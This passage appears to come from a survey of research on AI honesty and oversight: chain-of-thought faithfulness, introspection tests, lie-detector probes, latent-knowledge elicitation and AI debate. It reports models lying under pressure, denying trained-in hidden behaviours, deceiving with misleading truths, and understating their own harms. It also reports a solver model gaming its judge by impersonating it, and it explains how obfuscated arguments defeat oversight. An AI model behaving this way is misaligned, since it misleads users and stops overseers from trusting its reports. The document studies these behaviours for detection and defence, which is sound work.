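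Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, think it is a mistake to read a model's chain of thought as an explanation. They suggest imagining someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. Each time, the person can read the board and add one word. The person will write whatever helps in the next round, which may be only the results of longer calculations, or abbreviations that nobody else understands. The chain of thought is like the board because, apart from the question, it is the only information that carries over from one word to the next.

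Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, multiply each number so far by its counterpart in the reversed list, then add up the products. The list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 gives

$$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42$$

A program that writes the Catalan numbers one by one needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get 42, but the list doesn't show how it combined them. Another program might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well. The stored numbers cause the answer in both programs, but in the second, each is 10 more than the value it stands for.

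Levy and colleagues show that reasoning text could work like this, but they don't show that it usually does. In the television example, changing 24% to 20% led the model to multiply by 20%, which suggests that it sometimes reads its text much as people do.

### When reasoning text is informative

People may want to know whether a model's stated reasoning is a valid argument, whether the model used it to reach the answer, or whether it helps them predict what the model will do. The strongest defense of reading it is that it may help with prediction.

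METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the usual hints are too easy. A model can understand "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in its reasoning. Many dangerous plans would be too complicated to work out without writing. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer 4,056 as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. METR attached the clues to math problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and whose answers were too hard to guess, so if the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

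Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not work out the clue without writing, METR found only three where the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR then gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem and the reasoning, but no clue, and had it judge whether there had been one. o3 was right about 99.3% of the runs with clues and 96.2% of those without.

The models still didn't reliably admit to using a clue, even a hard one. METR used a relaxed standard that counted reasoning as faithful if it showed the main steps, whatever it said about where they came from. In an invented example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. The dream explanation is false, but a reader can see that the model didn't get 23 by solving the problem.

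| Reasoning text | Valid argument? | Used to reach the answer? | Helps predict behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% of 30% is 7.2%, on a problem the model can't do in its head | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying the 1, written after the answer 95 | Yes | No | Not if the model's own method fails |
| A cosine of 0.8, worked backward from the suggested 4 | No | Yes | No, because it hides the effect of the suggestion |
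| The calculation from the dream | No | Yes | Yes, because it shows that the answer came from outside the problem |

The detector also caught 99% of the clues that were easy enough to use without writing out any reasoning. One explanation is that a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when no solution comes before it. Misbehavior in ordinary use may not be so obvious from missing reasoning. METR also gave the models an unusual prompt to make them use the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

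As with the detectors of claims from memory, most alarms would be false if clue use were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, only about 2.5% of alarms would be correct. Even so, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

### Reports about planted states

Researchers can test a model's reports about itself more directly if they know what is happening inside it, and the easiest way to know is to insert a known state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and causally depends on the state it describes. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it learned to write this in training and didn't need to examine its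 own state. The state must also influence the report through the model's internal processing, rather than through earlier output that the model can read. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, so a state that only makes a certain word more likely is not enough. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that this last condition is met.

To plant the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded if it first said yes and then named the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials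 without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%.

The answers also contained details that nobody could check, such as how the thought felt. Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up.

Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's response where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model normally called it an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in the activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This report depended on an internal state, as Lindsey requires, but it was wrong about where the word came from, since he had inserted it both times.

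Injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models a general shift toward "yes" explained the entire result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found part of the same problem in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. At one setting, the model said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either at that layer, so bias probably doesn't account for all of those reports.

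A "no" isn't always a reliable report either. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed the injection before asking about it. The model's most likely answer was "no" with or without an injection, but the injection still shifted the probabilities, and did so less for unrelated questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to an injection by suppressing other features, which otherwise produce a default "no". When the researchers removed the direction in the model's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse may therefore also teach it to deny states it can detect.

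Noticing an injection is also different from identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into the Qwen model and into a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials at its best layer for detection, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Even the correct names are weak evidence that it recognized the concept, since injecting a concept makes a model more likely to write about it anyway. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something unusual has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

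## Honesty tests and what the model believes

A statement is accurate if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes and the speaker makes it because of that belief. Honesty requires both conditions because a statement can match a belief that didn't cause it, just as a juror's verdict can match evidence she ignored.

Suppose four models answer the question about the moon's diameter, and suppose we somehow know what each of them believes.

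| Case | Belief | Answer | True? | Matches the belief? | Given because of the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 3,457 km | 3,457 km | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lie that happens to be true | 3,457 km | 3,475 km | Yes | No | No |
| True answer given only to please | 3,475 km | 3,475 km | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest true answer | 3,475 km | 3,475 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second model tries to mislead the user, but the figure it believes is wrong, and the one it makes up instead happens to be right. The third model repeats the user's guess and would have repeated any other guess.

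A test that compares a model's answers with the facts fails an honest error but passes a lie that happens to be true. A test that compares them with the model's beliefs does the reverse. When an answer is both true and believed, neither test shows whether the model gave it for those reasons or because the user wanted to hear it. To find out, researchers have to change what the user wants to hear and check whether the answer changes, as Zhou and colleagues did when they repeated their questions without the user's suggestion.

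### What a truth benchmark measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes even if the model could have answered correctly.

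In 2021 the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human participant on 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family, perhaps because they had learned more of the misconceptions people write down. The trend reversed in later, even larger models. Neither trend is evidence about honesty. A model that warns of seven years' bad luck may have learned the superstition as fact and made an honest error, or it may have information that contradicts what it wrote. Lin and colleagues didn't try to find out which, because they thought research on model internals was not yet good enough to determine systematically what a model "knows".

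### Comparing an answer with a belief

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, object that developers often present truthfulness scores as evidence of honesty. Their own test compares a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question:

1. Choose a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
2. Give the model a *pressure prompt*, which creates a reason to say something false. It might ask for a speech by a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty.
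3. Ask the model about the proposition three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, record that the model has no belief.
4. Have another model identify which version of the proposition each answer commits to, and compare them by program. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

The benchmark has 1,500 such examples. Ren and colleagues list scores for ten models, whose share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. People labeled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time.

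Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lied more (a correlation of −0.60 between computation and honesty score). The scoring could explain some of the second correlation. The test counts a model as lying only if it contradicts a belief it holds consistently, and larger models pass the consistency checks more often. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can get a good score by being vague.

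MASK detects when a model lies by saying something it believes is false but is actually true, which TruthfulQA would score as truthful. But when an answer matches the model's belief, MASK can't distinguish whether the model gave it to be honest or to please.

### From consistent answers to a belief

Five consistent answers to neutral questions are good evidence that a model has a stable tendency to give that answer. To call a different answer under pressure a lie, researchers must also assume that the model still believes its original answer when it gives the new one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this assumption can fail.

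The model may treat the prompt as fiction, in which case a false answer would be part of a role rather than a lie. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, beginning "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use, and most judged the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question itself may have prompted that judgment, so the result doesn't show that the models had recognized the prompts as implausible while answering them.

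The prompt may also change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, but after a MASK prompt, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini's belief about its identity had probably changed in the Qwen case, which would make its false statement sincere. Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude both problems by avoiding obvious role-play and prompts that offer new evidence. In one of the benchmark's six categories, though, they don't test for a belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt in this category states the relevant facts, and the test assumes that the model believes them. The secret service example belongs to this category.

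Ren and colleagues offer some further evidence. They followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure, and its reports of having lied agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. But a model could produce the same agreement by comparing its earlier answer with what it would say now, even if nothing in the model had represented the answer as false while it was writing.

### When a representation counts as a belief

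Asking a model directly doesn't settle what it believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that a model needs only to give an answer that fits its training, whatever its internal state. They therefore trained their own probes using a method that other researchers had developed for separating true statements from false ones. On scientific facts, these probes were right 81 to 83% of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding other negated statements to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the training sentences, but the correlation did not hold when the sentences were negated.

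In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model a belief.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence, and it behaves sensibly with "not" and "and".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
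- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way that beliefs guide action, to determine what to write.

The first three concern what a representation contains and how researchers can read it. They can't distinguish belief from other properties that also satisfy them. For example, "true and easy to verify online" agrees with "true" on nearly any list of settled facts that researchers could use for training.

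The use condition is the causal one, because it requires that a representation affect what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers find the activation that seems to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and change it toward false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. A similar test for grammar is easier, because changing "people" from plural to singular should turn "are" into "is". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, because truthful and deceptive models both need true beliefs but use them differently.

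Lies make this even harder. A model that writes whatever the politician wants will deny that poverty was above 5% whether or not it believes the denial, so changing the belief might not change the speech. Evidence for the belief has to come from something else the model does. For example, in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to behave as though the user were female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", the model wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. The task never mentioned gender, but the model's assumption about it affected the translation.

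### Lying, or being told to lie

Many researchers have tried to train probes that detect lies directly. Their training data needs answers labeled as lies, and the easiest way to get these is to tell a model to lie. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), in part of Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers, an answer counts as a lie only if a prompt told the model to deceive and the model got wrong something it otherwise gets right. A probe trained on this data could do well by detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

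The best-known probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, has a purer form of this problem. It was trained on true scientific statements, cut off before the end, that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The same statements appear in both groups, so only the instruction differs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

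von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from the things that usually accompany it. They had models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In a second version, they placed both the true and the false answer after the flat-earther's prompt, so the prompt no longer gave the label away. They also wrote questions for which the right answer disobeys an instruction. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, "(13)" is correct but disobedient and "[11]" is wrong but obedient.

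The scores below, for Llama 3.3 70B, show how often each probe ranked a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranked the false answer higher.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts for true and false answers | Same prompt for both | True answer disobeys an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
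| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, some after an order to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first two rows are probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Both did well when the prompt revealed the label, but the first fell below chance when it didn't. In the last column, all four earlier probes mostly tracked obedience rather than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on data designed to separate the two, so its perfect score in that column is expected. Its 0.98 on the flat-earther and similar characters is better evidence. On another model, Gemma 4, however, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on every test of a known confusion and still scored 0.17 with shared prompts, so there must be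 other confusions that nobody has identified.

Von Klinski and colleagues also count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. A model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request is lying under this definition. They chose it because a false statement can do the same harm whatever the model's reason for making it. The definition is sensible for a safety monitor, but it makes the test less informative about lying in the usual sense.

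Probes may also detect the *topic* of lying. If researchers label an answer as deceptive because the model's reasoning mentions a plan to deceive, then every lie in their data comes with text about deception. Smith and colleagues warn that a probe could learn to recognize such text and miss any deception that the model doesn't write about.

Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models that lie because of training rather than a prompt. They made 13 models with hidden behaviors, including the one that conceals its view of the user's gender. The table gives each detector's median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it classified correctly.

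| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the chain of thought did much better, scoring 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to how they chose the examples, since they kept only those in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They had little choice, because researchers need to know what a model believes to know that it is lying, and finding that out is already a kind of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect.

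Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, a seller who has never sold a particular car before can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying "I've never had a complaint about this car".

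### Reporting what the model knows or what people would conclude

If detecting dishonesty is this hard, developers might try to train a model to report its beliefs honestly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why ordinary training may fail. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, some of which are too complicated for people to follow. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict correctly what the camera will show, the AI has to account for the picture, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

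Developers add a *reporter*, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer. This training could produce either of two very different reporters, both of which answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

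| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training can include only the first two rows, because people would label the third one wrongly. The reporters give the same answers on those rows and have the same loss, so training doesn't favor the translator. If a wrongly labeled case is included, it favors the simulator, which reproduces the mistake. The simulator's answers are well supported by everything a person can see, but the AI's knowledge that the diamond is gone doesn't influence them.

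Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. In their terms, an answer $y$ to a question about some fact $Y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the model's own picture of the world, given its observations $o$:

$$P_{\text{model}}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_{\text{model}}(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every } y'$$

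This definition only requires an answer to match the model's belief, so the answer given to please would pass. But Friedl and colleagues call a *model* honest only if its answers match its beliefs in every situation, including ones absent from training. A model that answers only to please its audience fails this requirement when the audience's beliefs differ from its own.

A theorem shows that if the people or programs grading the answers make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will end up simulating the graders. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or a simulator, and selecting only for performance can't guarantee the honest one. The theorem doesn't show that a simulator is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that choose between two equally successful models based on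 how they work internally.

Selecting for the right cause is difficult too. The simulator's answers depend only on the actions and the video, whereas the translator's also depend on the predictor's hidden state, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses the hidden state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video. Changing the state changes the answer, but the answer doesn't report what the state represents. This is a deviant causal chain, like the one from seeing Sylvia to believing that one's leg hurts.

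### What a confession shows

According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI trained models in 2025 to report their own misconduct in a separate confession after the main answer. The confession was rewarded for honesty, regardless of how well the model had done the task, so a model that admitted to a shortcut kept the reward the shortcut had earned. The trained models rarely failed to confess when they had misbehaved. Other researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and those models also became more willing to admit hidden goals.

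Without such training, models describe their own behavior inaccurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models predicted they would do, given an abstract description of a situation, with what they actually did. The correlation was 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behavior.

To interpret a high confession rate, we also need to know how often models confess to quirks they don't have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measured confessions of 14 implanted quirks and found that the rates varied greatly with the wording of the question. A control model with no implanted quirk also confessed, in specific and sinister terms, to wanting more user engagement and more data, but the details came largely from the question.

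An accurate confession may not have the cause it suggests. A model that admits to a false citation may just be rereading its answer, like GPT-4o when it reported having lied. The admission is still useful to a user, who mainly wants to know whether the citation is false.

A better test would use misconduct that leaves no trace in the text. Suppose two models write the same wrong answer to a math problem, one on purpose and the other because it can't solve the problem. If only the first confesses, and it can't reread its earlier reasoning, the confession must depend on something other than the transcript. Researchers could also insert another model's misconduct into a conversation as if the tested model had committed it. A model that confesses to this misconduct as readily as to its own is judging the text.

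## Debate and arguments chosen to win

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping fallible graders by adding a second model, which wins by exposing the first model's errors.

In a debate, two models see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than they do, decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. The central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, honesty is the winning strategy, and training models to win should make them honest.

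Suppose Alice claims that there are 168 prime numbers below 1,000, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many of the primes are below 500. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. If her total is right, Bob cannot win by disputing it.

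The full case for an answer is usually a tree of arguments, objections and replies that is too large to read. A debate follows one path through this tree, and Irving and colleagues argue that the path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters always make their strongest move. The winning argument can therefore support an answer even if neither model used that argument to reach it.

### Revealing a few pixels

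Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could not misreport a pixel.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Judge's accuracy with debate |
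|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

These results are based on whichever wrong digit worked best for the liar, but the liar had to name that digit in advance. Without that rule, debate raised accuracy only to 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six.

The pixels supported the correct label but didn't produce it. The researchers gave the honest player the right digit, and a search program then tried thousands of continuations of the game to find pixels that would convince the judge.

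### Debates between language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of GPT-4 Turbo a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each copy argued for one answer over three rounds. The judge couldn't see the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. For comparison, the researchers tried *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions.

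| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. When people misjudged a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations.

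The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so its arguments can't be why it took that side. Half the debaters had to defend a wrong answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested debate on nine tasks and found that it beat consultancy on all of them. When only the debaters could read the relevant article, most judges also did better with debate than alone, though giving them the article worked better still. On tasks such as math and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all. Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters passing on text that the judge lacked.

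Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges who heard only that model tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. Judges who also heard an opponent noticed wrong answers much more often. But the researchers picked these cases from existing debates, so each model was still arguing for its answer because they had told it to.

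*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) let models choose a side on subjective questions and found that they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If the same holds for factual questions, a debater assigned a wrong answer is easier to beat than one that sincerely believes it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic decided whether it agreed before writing any arguments, so neither had to defend an assigned answer. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better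 than the judge, and the judge tended to take its objections on trust and check less. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

People also benefit from debate, but perhaps not by much. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, on topics such as supersonic aircraft, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only slightly better than guessing, while consultancy brought no improvement. The low starting point partly reflects the design, which aimed for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken view. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet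 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The models in these experiments had not been trained for the debates, although debate was originally proposed as a training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported early success with training. In a larger test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on math problems with a weaker model as judge. In one version, the model played Alice, a solver rewarded whenever the judge accepted her solution. In the other, it also played Bob, a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejected the solution.

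Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. Before the end of training, almost all her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and her accuracy fell while her reward rose. With Bob, she didn't develop this behavior, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
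| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Bob was prompted to confirm correct solutions and did so early in training, but rarely conceded by the end because only rejections were rewarded. Bob also learned to win with long-winded critiques until the researchers imposed a length limit. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call the incentive to persuade the judge a fundamental tension in debate.

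### Evidence picked by an advocate

A debater shows the judge only evidence that helps its side, and the value of that evidence depends on what the debater had to choose from. Suppose there are ten documents about a claim. Each favors the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others, and the judge starts at even odds. If the judge reads two documents at random and both favor the claim, each document multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds become 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%.

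Now suppose an advocate reads all ten and shows the judge two that favor the claim. The judge may see the same two documents as before, but learns only that at least two of the ten were favorable. If $K$ is the number of favorable documents, the odds change by a factor of

$$\frac{P(K \ge 2 \mid \text{true})}{P(K \ge 2 \mid \text{false})} = \frac{1 - 0.4^{10} - 10(0.6)(0.4^9)}{1 - 0.6^{10} - 10(0.4)(0.6^9)} \approx \frac{0.998}{0.954} \approx 1.05$$

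The probability that the claim is true rises only to 51%, because even an advocate for a false claim can find two favorable documents 95% of the time. A judge who overlooks how the advocate selected the documents will be much too confident.

Letting an opponent show two unfavorable documents doesn't solve the problem. The judge is back at even odds, because the ten documents are equally likely to include at least two favorable and two unfavorable ones whether the claim is true or false.

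An opponent can restore the lost information by checking a statement about all ten documents. The advocate labels each one favorable or unfavorable, and the opponent may challenge one label. The judge reads the challenged document, and the advocate loses if the label is wrong, while the opponent loses if it is right. The advocate's best policy is therefore to label every document correctly, so the judge learns how many are favorable by reading at most one.

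| What the judge learns | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two random documents are both favorable | 2.25 | 69% |
| An advocate found two favorable documents | 1.05 | 51% |
| An advocate found two favorable documents and an opponent found two unfavorable ones | 1 | 50% |
| Seven documents are favorable and three are not | 5.06 | 84% |

Irving and colleagues suggest a similar procedure, in which one debater summarizes the evidence and the other challenges any part of the summary. They expect it to work when the pieces of evidence combine simply, as here, but are unsure about other cases. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge can decide correctly after inspecting very little of a debate, even on complex tasks.

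The procedure fails if the opponent hasn't seen all the documents, can't spot the wrong label, or gains nothing by exposing it. It also fails if the judge can't tell which side a document supports, or if the rules exclude the evidence that matters. In the digit experiment, the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player therefore couldn't show an empty spot where an 8 would have a line, and liars were especially successful at passing off other digits as 8s.

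### The case that support is enough

Debate's supporters can accept that winning arguments don't reveal why a model gave its answer. Their argument would go like this:

1. When capable models debate, the judge reaches true answers.
2. True answers are all that the overseer needs.
3. A model trained this way also gives true answers when nobody debates them.

If all of this holds, the debaters' motives don't matter, just as a correct proof establishes a theorem even if its author only wanted a prize.

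Debate can produce good results even when the debaters are told to mislead. In one of the 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge and told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to make the judge reach the wrong verdict. Because training rewarded only winning, Alice learned to ignore her instructions and solve the problems. Bob kept inventing errors, which often fooled the judge, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as without the misleading instructions. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal.

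### Flaws that nobody can find

The debate about prime numbers works because Bob can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people about physics problems, in which dishonest debaters removed this advantage by making *obfuscated arguments*. Both sides know that such an argument contains an error, but neither can find it.

The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. An honest debater can quickly prove that it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above $X$, so it has no prime factors. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors are.

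A dishonest debater can keep splitting each claim into smaller steps. In a version that Barnes and Christiano work out in formal logic, every round of splitting doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 steps, so a judge who checks one at random will find the flaw about once in a thousand tries, and a long honest argument looks almost the same.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA-2048 argument itself to fool anyone, because the honest debater could explain that finding the factors is much harder than checking the proof. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these were harder to distinguish from honest arguments.

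Barnes and Christiano rejected the idea of detecting an argument chosen to win by asking whether it is why the debater believes the conclusion, because an honest argument may also fail that test. An expert may reach a conclusion by intuition or a shortcut and then have to construct a different argument that the judge can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an AI's own computation may be short even when a version that people can check is too long to write out.

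*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that obfuscation no longer helps the prover win. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one of Bob's estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA-2048 case, Bob can give both of Alice's claims a probability of 50%. She can't show that either estimate is wrong without knowing where the factors are, so her argument fails.

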